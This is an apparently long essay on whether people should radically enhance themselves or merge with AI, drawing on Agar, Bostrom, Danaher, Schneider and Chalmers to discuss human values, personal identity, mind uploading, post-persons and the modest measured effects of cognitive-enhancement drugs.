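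Brennan lists four signs that an enhancement is radical: it lets people do something no unenhanced human could do, it raises a serious debate about whether enhanced people would have a different moral status, it greatly changes how vulnerable they are, and it leaves them and unenhanced people unable to relate to each other. He treats the first sign as necessary, but none of the four as proof. The 10-foot jump has only the first, whereas a fast upload would probably have all four.

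The vagueness matters little to Agar's argument, because he objects only to clear cases of radical enhancement. It is a bigger problem for a regulator, who has to approve or refuse particular devices and so needs a limit. Davies offers the analogy of friends walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the further they go. If they never stop, they will never enjoy it, so at some point they sit down, even though the next stretch is a little nicer. A regulator could likewise defend having a limit without proving that it belonged at exactly that point, though people might still press to move it.

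### The objection that the line is arbitrary

A more serious objection is that there is no special reason to set the limit at today's human range. Agar sets it at what is *currently* possible, which changes over time. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines an eighteenth-century predecessor of Agar's who foresaw modern computers. Computers would have raised human intellectual powers far beyond anything possible at the time, so the predecessor could have condemned them on the same ground as Agar condemns radical enhancement, but few people today would agree.

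A defender of Agar can reply that a computer on a desk is external assistance, not enhancement. But the objection still applies if the computer is inside the head. A chip that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would let people far exceed the human record for arithmetic, yet few people care much about long multiplication, and it is hard to see what they would lose by using the chip.

Agar should therefore concede that exceeding the human range is not in itself a reason to refuse an enhancement. This is consistent with his theory, since he does not assume that every capacity becomes harmful beyond some level.

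In *Human nature and enhancement*, Buchanan (2008) goes further and doubts that human nature can supply the limits at all. He argues that altering or even destroying human nature is not wrong in itself, because it contains bad characteristics as well as good ones. He adds that people could still tell good from bad, since they already have a conception of the good by which they judge human nature. Groll and Lott quote Frances Kamm making the same point: "The human and the good are distinct conceptual categories".

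In a later book, which Blackford quotes, Buchanan adds that evolution "inevitably produces suboptimal designs". Ageing is an example, because natural selection does little to remove genes that cause harm only after people have had their children. Kahane and Savulescu similarly ask anyone who opposes raising a capacity whether it would be better to lower it. If not, the present level must be the best one, which is unlikely because evolution favoured whatever helped people to reproduce in a very different environment.

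These arguments succeed against anyone who thinks the human range is good because it is natural, but Agar holds that some experiences are properly valuable to human beings even if other creatures would have no use for them. Blackford doubts that this claim helps Agar much. People everywhere care about survival, their families and, to some degree, other people, but beyond that their values differ widely. Many also resent their limits, and the wish to escape them may itself be part of human nature. Blackford thinks Agar would do better to appeal to the values he shares with his readers. Davies goes further and appeals to the values of the individual.

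Both suggestions make Agar's case depend more on the values test and less on the range test. The range test is still useful as a warning, even if today's limits are not good ones, because someone who goes far past them has nobody to learn from. The same would have been true of someone who went far past the limits of the eighteenth century.

### Applying the tests

Proposals for merging with AI would usually change several capacities at once, but the tests apply to one capacity at a time. A single implant might improve memory beyond any human record, leave reasoning unchanged and slightly reduce creativity. Anyone judging it should list each capacity it would change, including any it would reduce, and apply all three tests to each. Improving a capacity can also have drawbacks. Jotterand mentions that a better memory might help with some tasks but cause overload.

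Anyone who calls an enhancement "radical" should then specify both the capacity and the test it meets, because each test supports a different response. If the new level is only beyond the human range, the problem is a lack of precedent, which careful trials could gradually supply. If the level is within the human range but very far from where the person started, it makes sense to go slowly and let the person stop along the way. If the change would replace what the person most cares about, that is a reason to refuse it, unless the person would be glad to lose those values. When the tests disagree about possible harm to the person, the values test should decide, and the other two should serve as warnings if its result is uncertain.

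The range test, by contrast, determines whether an enhancement could match superhuman AI. Even a change that is huge for the person may fall short. An ordinary adult who gained 60 IQ points might need years to adjust, but would be no more capable than people whom AI already outperforms in some fields.

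## What radical enhancement might cost in human experience

Agar thinks that raising human abilities far beyond their present range would probably replace much of what a person cares about, and that the person would lose a great deal even if the enhancement worked perfectly. His argument is about how well a life goes for the person living it (prudential value), not about whether radical enhancement would be morally wrong or bad for society.

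### Internal and external goods

Agar starts from the distinction between external and internal goods, which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained with chess. A strong player can win prize money, which is an external good because the player could have got the same money in other ways. Working out a plan or thinking through an endgame is an internal good because it exists only in playing the game.

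A capacity such as intelligence has instrumental value if it brings external goods, such as wealth or a scientific discovery. Agar says it also has intrinsic value, which depends on the internal goods it "yields". John Danaher, who discusses Agar's book on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, finds that word unclear, because someone who never uses a talent for chess does none of the planning that chess involves. He suggests that capacities let people take part in activities, and that the internal goods belong to the activities. If so, a greater capacity could leave someone worse off by spoiling an activity for them.

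### The two ideals

Agar's two ideals of enhancement rest on this distinction. Under the objective ideal, more capacity never makes a life go worse, though the first 400 years added to a lifespan may be worth more than the next 400. Agar suspects that Kurzweil and fellow transhumanist Max More think this way because they value human capacities mainly for what they produce. The anthropocentric ideal also counts internal goods, so the benefit of enhancement can fall after a point. Agar treats the ideals as two ways of measuring the same enhancement, not as a correct view and a mistaken one.

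The invented figures below illustrate how the two measures can diverge. They show how much different levels of intelligence would be worth to one imaginary person.

| Level of intelligence | External goods | Internal goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Best human level | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Slightly beyond it | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Far beyond it | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| Vastly beyond it | 25 | 0 | 25 |

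The external goods increase with each row of the table, though by less each time, so someone who counted only those goods would always want more enhancement. The total peaks just beyond the human range and then falls. An enhancement meant to keep pace with AI that outperforms people at nearly everything would have to reach the bottom rows, past that peak.

Even there, the person has a total of 25, more than the 20 they started with. A falling curve therefore shows only that radical enhancement is worse than stopping earlier, not that it is worse than no enhancement. The fall also depends on how large the external goods are. If vast intelligence brought external goods worth 40, the last row would have the highest total even with no internal goods left. Agar answers that people could get such goods without changing themselves, for example by building better machines.

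Danaher adds that a supporter of the objective ideal can also value internal goods. Perhaps these goods rise with ability too, in which case the two measures would agree. Agar therefore has to explain why internal goods would ever fall as ability rises.

### Veridical engagement

His explanation relies on what he calls veridical engagement. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) defines this as being able to imagine oneself more or less accurately in an activity or state of being. The concept draws on simulation theory, a psychological theory that people understand one another by running a rough copy of the other person's mental processes in their own minds. The philosopher Gregory Currie has used the theory to explain how readers engage with fiction. It also helps explain why people picture animals as thinking like humans, since people can only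 run the simulation on a human mind.

An average chess player can read Garry Kasparov's notes on a game and see what he was trying to do, partly because Kasparov was once about as good as they are. Nobody can follow the reasoning of the computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. Agar thinks this difference is why people kept watching human players after machines overtook them.

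His other case is the marathon. In 2008 Haile Gebrselassie won in Berlin in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and people began to argue about whether anyone would soon break two hours. Agar contrasts this with the respirocyte, a robot proposed by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. It would be a thousandth of a millimetre wide and would carry oxygen in the blood in place of haemoglobin. Runners with respirocytes could sprint for 15 minutes or more. A 26.2-mile race would no longer test them, so they might need one of 262 miles, and Agar expects that people today would find the longer race less exciting.

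In his letter to Danaher, Agar applied the same reasoning beyond sport, writing that many of the experiences and achievements that matter most to people depend on people having human-level capacities. People care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they learn about human beings and the distinctively human ways they relate to those closest to them. A reader who immediately understood every character might find little left to enjoy.

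Agar accepts that superhuman activities might have internal goods. People might find these activities thrilling once they were superhuman, much as adults enjoy things that mean nothing to children. He claims only that these goods have no such value for people as they are now.

### The chess chip

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical brain chip with all of Deep Blue's powers, including its store of 700,000 chess games. Its owner could play Deep Blue on equal terms, but would miss Kasparov's experience of developing a talent over many years. Agar also thinks chess would lose its point if every player had such a chip.

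The reviewer doubts that last step, arguing that players with chips would still have room for ingenuity unless the chips contained every logically possible game, which is fantasy. This seems right about the contest, but whether the players would enjoy it depends on how the chip works. If the chip simply supplied good moves, its owner would do no planning and might as well be moving the pieces for someone else. A much weaker chip that supplied moves of ordinary grandmaster strength would spoil the game in the same way, although that level is within the human range. The harm comes from handing the thinking over to the chip, so moderate enhancement can cause it too.

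Suppose instead that the chip let its owner consciously survey 200 million positions a second. The owner would then be doing the thinking, and might love it. Agar's objection to this chip must be that the experience would be too unlike human thought for anyone today to see what would be good about it.

### Interest and value

Danaher replies that this is only a psychological explanation of why superhuman feats don't excite people, and that Agar needs to show what people have reason to value. When Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) set out an earlier version of Agar's argument in steps, Danaher had to add the first premise himself, which was that people should honour or promote what is valuable. That premise is fairly uncontroversial, but it helps Agar only if he can first show which things are valuable.

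Agar could answer that people's reactions to the examples are intuitions about value, and philosophers often argue from intuitions. Danaher points out that the argument would then rest entirely on those reactions. The theory of veridical engagement would add nothing unless being able to imagine something is part of what makes it valuable.

Being able to imagine an experience doesn't seem to make it more valuable. Most people can imagine toothache very accurately, but that doesn't make it any better. Conversely, Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, observes that children find it hard to understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, which many adults value highly. People who can't imagine a way of life are badly placed to judge whether they would enjoy it. This is a good reason to be careful about giving up a life they know to be worthwhile, but it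 isn't evidence that the unknown life is bad.

Danaher also finds a superhuman marathon easy to imagine, because he can imagine running at sprint speed and running for a very long time, and he sees no difficulty in combining them. A greatly extended life might likewise be more of what people already have. He agrees with Agar about Deep Blue, however. Danaher's objection works well against the respirocyte race, but less well against Agar's fifteen-minute marathon, because nobody knows how it would feel to run that fast. An enhanced activity becomes hard to imagine when the enhancement changes what the activity is like, and some enhancements could let people far exceed the human record without changing that very much.

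### Whether new goods would replace the old

Radically enhanced people might find new internal goods. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that anyone brilliant enough to be bored by today's hardest medical and mathematical problems could find harder ones. Bostrom argues that posthuman life could be better by values people already hold. He defines a posthuman as someone whose health, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. He thinks some posthuman lives would be very good and others wretched, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman in one way or another.

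Bostrom describes someone who improves in stages. At first the person reasons more clearly, hears more in music and feels more warmly towards the people they love. By their 170th birthday they are playing a new kind of game that combines dance and humour with faculties that humans lack, and they still work hard to help people in trouble. The story makes it believable that a posthuman could have friends and a conscience, but Bostrom chose the details, and he says that we can't imagine much beyond this stage.

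Bostrom also argues that internal goods probably keep rising with ability beyond the human range. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. He thinks this would still be true if they spent the rest of their lives in solitary confinement with their instruments, where more skill could bring them no money or fame. If the most able people are the best judges of what further ability is worth, then internal goods are still rising at the top of the human range, and it would be odd if they stopped there. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that the most able may be the people who wanted ability most from the start. Agar can accept the conclusion, because in the table internal goods keep rising just past the best human level and collapse only later.

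Bostrom also argues that posthumans could think more thoughts, feel more emotions and live more kinds of life than humans can, so it would be surprising if all the best ones were within human reach. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and tells the villagers that so much land probably contains something of enormous value.

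This makes it likely that excellent posthuman lives are possible, but it is a weaker reason for any particular villager to leave, because the larger space must contain more bad lives as well as more good ones. The villagers also have a witness, and could walk home if they disliked what they found. Nobody has yet seen a posthuman life, though, and someone who tried one might be unable to go back, or no longer want to.

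### The reversal test

Supporters of enhancement often suspect that people prefer human life as it is because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those used to a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group of customers had. In that second group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% wanted the first group's more reliable one.

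Kahane and Savulescu test opposition to raising a capacity by asking opponents whether lowering it would be better. Anyone who rejects both changes believes that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels are local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans happened to be at one. Anyone who believes that they are should explain why, and without an explanation it is reasonable to suspect bias.

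Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies, which is a good reason not to change them. The same reasoning is much weaker for intelligence, because modern life demands literacy, numeracy and long concentration on abstract material, which life on the savanna did not. A critic could also argue that the change would cost too much or be too risky.

Bostrom and Ord answer with a story. A poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy can permanently raise everyone's intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Using the therapy seems clearly right. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster unless they prevent it. Pouring in more poison would be absurd. But if it is good to let intelligence rise then, it is hard to see why raising it before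 the disaster would have been bad.

The story is a strong argument against the view that human intelligence is exactly right as it is, but Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so for him the best level is somewhere above the present average and below the clearly superhuman. Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

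They also imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today. They ask whether it would be better at any point in the series to keep the brain damage. Agar would have to say that people should stop becoming more intelligent at some point, but he could not say exactly when.

A series of changes can do serious harm even if no single step does. Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and slowly drift apart until they stay together only to impress voters. In the end they look back on their early love as naive. He thinks that if they could have foreseen this at the beginning, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

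### Keeping what one already values

The reversal test detects errors of judgement, and attachment to something familiar need not be an error. Bostrom and Ord mention an experiment that gave each student either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random allocation should have left about half of them wanting the other gift. Bostrom and Ord do not rely on this result, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. Agar's argument is closer to the mug example than to the electricity example. He thinks people should judge an enhancement by the values they have now, even if they would be delighted with the result afterwards.

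The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended attachments of this kind. As Davies explains, Cohen held that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could destroy it and make something better. Someone who owns a beautiful statue has a reason not to break it up to carve a more beautiful one. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify the loss. Davies finds the idea most convincing for close relationships. Someone who would drop a friend for a kinder and funnier one is not a good friend, because friends value each other and the years they have shared, not just kindness and humour.

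In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) develop Cohen's remarks into a new argument against enhancement, but do not think it supports a general objection. According to Davies, they point out that some enhancements respect existing value and others might even be necessary to preserve it. A better memory, for instance, could help old friends remember their past.

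Blackford thinks people plausibly have to choose by their present values, since he doubts that any values are objectively authoritative. But he adds that present values include some openness to change. Agar grants that people want longer lives and greater powers, but fears that radical enhancement would promote some human values at the expense of others. Agar and Bostrom can therefore both appeal to present values, and much of their disagreement is about what radical enhancement would do to the person.

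### How much a person's outlook would change

Davies examines Agar's predictions about couples. If only one partner becomes vastly more intelligent, Agar expects that partner to lose interest in what the two used to enjoy, until the relationship resembles one between an adult and a child. They might still love each other, but not as equals. If both become vastly more intelligent, Agar expects their interests to diverge.

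Davies sees no good reason to expect the second outcome, because intelligence is only one of the things that shape people's tastes. He is also less gloomy about the unequal couple, because highly intelligent people can enjoy simple activities as long as they have other things to occupy them, and the couple could still share food, travel, sex and conversation. Many relationships keep their value, though in a very different form, when one partner develops dementia.

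He admits that the comparison with dementia may go too far. Someone with dementia needs care and may be less aware of the gap, and couples would avoid the illness if they could. Radical enhancement could also open a wider gap than any couple has yet faced. Davies concludes that the risk to existing relationships is real, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it. This is awkward for Agar, because only very powerful enhancements would cause the changes he fears, and those enhancements may also bring very large benefits.

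Agar accepts the changes of growing up, though he finds them a bit tragic, and thinks it would be unwise to take a "Peter Pan" pill that kept someone in childhood forever. He thinks the sacrifice is worth it because it leads to adulthood, a long period in which people's values are fairly stable and they can make lasting plans. Someone who kept being enhanced would give up that stability and might never find it again. Davies replies that such a person could stop at a higher level and settle there. If a stable period is what matters, it need not be the one humans have now.

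### Refusing for oneself

Someone can decline radical enhancement because it would put their marriage or their love of Austen at risk, and still believe that posthuman lives are as good as human ones, or better. Similarly, a mother would not exchange her daughter for a cleverer and happier child, and she can be right without thinking that other children are worse. Agar's argument supports that kind of refusal but does not show that posthuman lives are worse, and it gives much less reason to refuse to people who have little they want to keep. Davies points out that some people do not see relationships as central to who they are, and that others dislike who they are and would welcome a change. A lonely physicist who longed to understand something beyond any human mind might accept radical enhancement and, like the mother, would be judging by present values.

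## Whether the enhanced person would still be the same person

The lonely physicist has a reason to accept radical enhancement only if he or she survives to enjoy the understanding. If the treatment replaced the physicist with a brilliant new person in the same body, the physicist would gain nothing. Even a physicist who survived might lose interest in physics.

In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher separates two senses of identity that match these two dangers. Metaphysical identity is what makes someone the same person they were ten minutes ago. Evaluative identity is whatever makes continued existence worthwhile to that person. People can keep either one without the other. A banker who joins a silent monastery is still the same person, though he may no longer care about anything he cared about before. A woman's exact duplicate would love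 her children just as she does but would not be her, so its existence would be little comfort to her if she were about to die.

### Memory and the enhanced self

Agar thinks radical enhancement threatens identity in both senses, and his argument starts from autobiographical memory, people's memory of events in their own lives. The brain keeps an outline of each event rather than a full recording, and fills it in from what the person knows, can do and cares about at the time of remembering. Agar's example is Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that Alzheimer's disease left many of the outlines intact but destroyed the background knowledge Reagan needed to fill them in.

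Radical enhancement would also change that background, though by adding to it. Enhanced people could look up their past in recordings, but they might not think it worth the trouble. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote about this, but if he were radically enhanced, the ride might seem as forgettable as a walk in the park. Agar finds the same effect in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, in which Anaplian leaves a world with sixteenth-century technology, learns to sense radio waves and switch off pain, and cares less and less about who she used to be. Agar claims that this is a risk people would be wise to avoid, not that it would always happen.

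This is weak as an argument about survival. Most adults remember little of being five and find much of what they do remember trivial, yet nobody thinks the five-year-old died. Reagan's case is also different, because he was unable to remember his past, while the enhanced Danaher would only be uninterested in his.

The argument is more convincing about what people want from survival. In his letter to Danaher, Agar describes an "evaluative interest in identity" as a way to express what people would lose through radical enhancement, since it makes their future existence less valuable to them now. Danaher compares the decision to a game against one's future self. People considering smoking know that they will later want cigarettes, so they can't rely on their later selves to protect their health. Similarly, someone considering radical enhancement can't rely on the enhanced self to protect a marriage.

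### The comparison with childhood

Bostrom and Ord point out that people already go through a similar change when they grow up. Children lose interest in hide-and-seek and comic books, and most are later glad that they grew up. Going from human adult to posthuman might be just as welcome.

Agar has two answers, which Danaher sets out in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). First, growing up is slower and takes effort, whereas an implant that replaced the parts of the brain used for mathematics could give someone new abilities almost at once. Second, adulthood has a particular purpose. Agar defines it as the stage at which a person has the physical, mental and emotional resources to make final plans for their life. Childhood prepares for that stage, so a child's plans don't have the same authority. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old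 marry or join the army, however well the child argues for it, because the adult the child will become would be better informed and might reject the choice.

Adults who expected radical enhancement would be in the position of an eight-year-old again. They would have to treat a marriage or a lifelong love of Jane Austen as provisional, because a better-informed future self might dismiss it. Unlike a child, they would have no parents who had already made the transition to guide them. Adults who don't expect radical enhancement have no such future self to consider, so they don't need to treat these commitments as provisional.

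Danaher objects that Agar comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which nobody should want further changes, which assumes what he needs to prove. He also doubts that one stage of life has authority over another, and notes that the first few people to become posthuman could guide others. Agar replies that the authority comes from rational capacities, which adults have even when they use them badly.

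That reply creates a new difficulty. Parents can overrule the eight-year-old because the child doesn't know what marriage involves. An enhanced self might know something equally important about an adult's marriage, in which case the adult might be better off finding it out. But if the enhanced self would merely have different tastes, it is no better a judge of the marriage than the adult is now. Agar can still make the more modest point that it's hard to commit fully to anything while expecting soon to stop caring about it.

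### Gradual change and dementia

Danaher also asks why the change has to be sudden, since a person could become posthuman in many small stages, each closely linked to the one before, as an embryo becomes an infant and then an adult. Agar answers that an abrupt change is more frightening, but that people can have good reason to resist a gradual one too. Dementia usually comes on slowly, and people still want to prevent it.

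The comparison with dementia shows that a loss is still a loss when it happens slowly, but it doesn't show that enhancement is a loss. Dementia takes away abilities, including the ability to recognise one's family, without adding any. Enhancement adds abilities, and the loss Agar predicts is of interest rather than of ability. Unlike someone halfway through dementia, a person halfway through a series of enhancements could also understand what was happening and decide to stop. The danger is that by then the person might no longer see any reason to stop.

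Enhancing a person gradually does more to address the worry that they wouldn't survive than the worry that they would lose their values. If a person survives through overlapping memories, beliefs and intentions, a series of small changes can preserve those links throughout. But the person who results may no longer care about anything that mattered to them before the changes began.

Agar conceded in his letter that children born with radical enhancements avoid both problems. He compared becoming posthuman himself to becoming a chimpanzee, because his own values would make either change wrong for him. Enhancing the next generation, however, does not help an adult who wants to keep up with AI.

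### Schneider on replacing the brain

Merging raises the question of survival much more directly, because it might involve replacing the brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses this in her book *Artificial You* (2019). In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Cody Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which enhances all the customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. They advise customers to find out first what their essential properties are, the features without which they would cease to exist. In their view, anyone who knowingly gave one up would be committing suicide.

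Philosophers disagree about which features a person must keep to survive enhancement. If a person is essentially a living brain and body, moving to silicon is fatal. If a person is a soul, anyone considering the move needs some reason to think the soul will stay with the new hardware. If people survive through continuity of memory and personality, they could in principle move to silicon, as long as the enhancements did not change their psychology too drastically. Some philosophers think there is no self at all, in which case nobody survives from one day to the next even without enhancement, and there is no survival for the move to threaten.

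Transhumanists such as Kurzweil usually favour a version of the psychological view that Schneider calls patternism. It holds that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever the pattern does. In a Nautilus extract from the book, Schneider tests this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but after the scan he is still in his dying one, while the android takes over his life. Both have his pattern, yet they are two people, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

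A patternist could add that the person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which the original Jake does and the android doesn't. But Schneider points out that this would rule out uploading as a way to survive. *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports the further problem that the amended theory gives no principled line between uploading and lesser enhancements.

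Schneider also worries about consciousness, because nobody knows whether microchips can support it. If they can't, someone who replaced the relevant parts of the brain would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves normally but experiences nothing. In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* she recommends great care about adding even a single chip. That seems too cautious for an implant that only reads signals, because it leaves the neurons in place. The warning applies much more strongly to devices that take over the work of brain tissue, which Turner and Schneider provisionally advise people to avoid in favour of biological enhancements.

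### The wager against uploading

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that people can reject uploading without first settling these questions. He treats the decision as a bet on either Kurzweil, who believes that computers will be able to think, or the philosopher John Searle, who denies it. Searle imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. People outside would think he understood Chinese, but he would only be matching symbols. Searle argues that computers, too, only match symbols. If he is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts, and anyone who uploads and destroys the original brain dies.

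People who decline to upload their minds stay alive whether Kurzweil or Searle is right, and they can still have any enhancement that leaves the brain intact. People who upload gain vastly greater powers if Kurzweil is right but die if Searle is right. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% sure of Kurzweil's view should decline.

Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011). In an earlier version of the argument, Agar had written that the wager required only a probability above zero that Searle was right. Levy objected that people can't avoid every action that carries some risk of death, because there are far too many. As Danaher explains in a second article for the IEET, these include crossing the road and getting the modest brain implants that Agar accepts, since the theory of the brain that makes the implants seem safe could be wrong. Levy also thought uploading was less likely to mean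 death than Agar supposed.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar accepted that it matters how large the risk is that an upload would not be conscious. He argued that the risk is still large enough to matter, because intelligent people with the same facts agree with Searle, and no experiment can prove them wrong. An upload would insist that it was conscious, but Searle would expect that from a machine that imitated people well.

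Whether uploading is worth the risk depends heavily on how good life would be afterwards. As a rough calculation, suppose that life with an enhanced biological brain is worth 1, death is worth 0 and a successful upload is worth *v*. If the upload works with probability *p*, uploading has the higher expected value when *p* × *v* is greater than 1. At Agar's 80%, *v* has to exceed 1.25, so a life more than 25% better would justify the risk for someone who only wanted the best average result. If the risk of death were 1%, a life about 1% better would be enough.

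Agar therefore needs to show that uploading would add little, and he tries to do so by analogy with gambling for money. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million satisfies most of their wishes. He expects biological enhancement to give people long, healthy lives and better minds, and thinks they have few wishes that only an upload could satisfy. He adds that uploading might even be worse if it made parents stop caring about their children.

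This is plausible for healthy people in a peaceful world. Agar admits that the bet is different for someone with terminal cancer, who would give up very little by uploading. It would also be different if biological humans could not live safely alongside superhuman AI, as supporters of merging say. They therefore disagree with Agar about the value of staying human as well as the risk of uploading.

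### Chalmers's case for gradual uploading

Chalmers takes both dangers seriously but is more hopeful. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did. After 100 months Dave has no biological brain left, but he has behaved normally throughout.

Dave's consciousness might have vanished suddenly, faded slowly or stayed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that it would vanish at the replacement of a single neuron. If it faded, Dave would at some point have lost much of his experience, perhaps all his colour vision, and yet sincerely report that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that implausible too, so he concludes that consciousness would most likely remain.

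Agar describes almost the same situation and is not reassured. He compares it to that of an Alzheimer's patient whose electronic assistant supplies forgotten names. The patient would probably know about the assistant, but a person whose neurons were being replaced might never notice the decline, because they would still manage every task as before. Chalmers and Agar each rely on a judgement about whether a mind could be so badly mistaken about itself, and no known test would show who is right.

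Chalmers makes a similar argument about survival. Replacing 1% of Dave's brain in a month doesn't seem to turn him into someone else, and if he is the same person after each month, he is still the same person after 100 months. A critic could answer that many small changes can add up to a large one, and that Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone.

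Chalmers also gives an argument against survival. If a company scanned Dave's brain without harming it and ran a copy, most people would say that the man was Dave and the copy wasn't. It's hard to see how destroying the man could turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers would therefore hesitate before an upload that scanned and destroyed his brain at once, but would happily choose gradual uploading if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which he cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and built a duplicate from new matter, while 31% thought the person would die.

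### A merge that keeps the person

Chalmers's argument is strongest when the new circuits do exactly what the old neurons did. Dave's consciousness seems safe because his thinking doesn't change, but for the same reason he is no more intelligent after 100 months than before. To match superhuman AI, he would have to think faster and differently. Chalmers believes that a person could survive even a wholly new mental architecture if each step preserved reasonable psychological continuity, but this is a separate claim that he defends only briefly. Agar suggests that there may be a speed above which thought can't be conscious, since the brain's fastest processes, such as those that keep a person upright, are unconscious. If so, an upload might be unable to think faster than that and remain conscious.

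An implant that leaves the brain in control will probably preserve the person, but the brain's limits may keep that person far behind AI. Schneider says that consciousness could be "a sort of design ceiling" on how far people can increase their intelligence, one that machines would not have. Merging with AI in a way that removes this ceiling would move most of the thinking into the machine, and Kurzweil himself expects the biological part to become trivial. The person might not survive that, or might survive with entirely different concerns.

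The dilemma would fail if a psychological theory of identity is true and chips can support consciousness, because gradual uploading would then preserve the person while allowing further enhancement. But nobody is likely to know whether both conditions hold before the first people have to decide, and even if those people survived, they could lose what they cared about. Someone who merges to keep a job or a place among the most intelligent beings would be taking a very large risk for a fairly modest reward. The dilemma also matters only if people need to match AI to achieve their purpose in merging. Those who wanted a link to help them supervise AI might need only a much smaller change.

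### Post-persons

Radical enhancement could also harm people who refuse it. Most people today think that a rock has no moral status, a cat has some, and all persons have the same high status, however clever or kind they are. Agar worries that radical cognitive enhancement would create "post-persons" with a still higher status. His *Truly Human Enhancement* considers several accounts of what might raise moral status, including better moral dispositions, a freer and more conscious mind, and a greater ability to cooperate.

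Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the danger of creating post-persons with the example of a burning building. A rescuer who can save either a cat or a person should save the person. Likewise, a rescuer who can save either a post-person or an ordinary person might have to leave the ordinary person behind. Humans also kill animals in medical experiments for the sake of people, and post-persons could use the same reasoning to sacrifice humans for something important enough to them.

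The reviewer replies that wiser beings might treat others better. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that humans badly underrate the moral status of animals. If he is right, post-persons with better moral judgement would recognise this mistake and avoid repeating it with humans. Brennan agrees that they might regard ordinary people as equals, but thinks Agar's point still holds because nobody can know this beforehand, and humanity's treatment of animals is a bad precedent.

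Agar expects cognitively enhanced beings to be better than humans at judging moral status, and he predicts that they would probably find a real difference between themselves and ordinary people. But they might equally conclude that anyone who can reason and plan a life has full moral status, just as people today don't think a genius has a stronger right to life than anyone else. Humans can't rely on the superior judgement of enhanced beings while also claiming to know what it would be.

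Even post-persons who believed in equality might not act on it, just as many people who think factory farming is wrong still eat its products. In his paper on uploading, Agar considers a proposal by the transhumanist James Hughes for a democracy that gives enhanced and unenhanced people equal rights. Agar thinks this could work while the gap between them was moderate and fairly constant, but doubts it would last if uploaded people grew more powerful at an accelerating rate. People who refused enhancement would then depend on the goodwill of much stronger beings, a position that merging with AI was supposed to help humans avoid.

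## How far drugs and genetic selection could raise human ability, and how soon

Drugs and embryo selection avoid most of the dangers of replacing a brain, because a drug's effects wear off and choosing between embryos alters nobody who already exists. Both are already on sale. But they may not raise ability enough, or soon enough, to matter once AI outperforms people at nearly everything.

### Drugs

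Healthy people who want to think better mostly take caffeine, modafinil (a treatment for sleep disorders) or stimulants used to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall). Researchers usually express the benefit as an effect size, which is the average score on the drug minus the average on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 is comparable to 3 IQ points.

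The measured effects are about that small. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials and found an overall effect of 0.21 for methylphenidate, 0.12 for modafinil, and no reliable effect for dextroamphetamine. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an older meta-analysis with a much higher figure for methylphenidate, 1.4. But according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, that meta-analysis found a benefit for memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function, the ability to plan and control one's behaviour.

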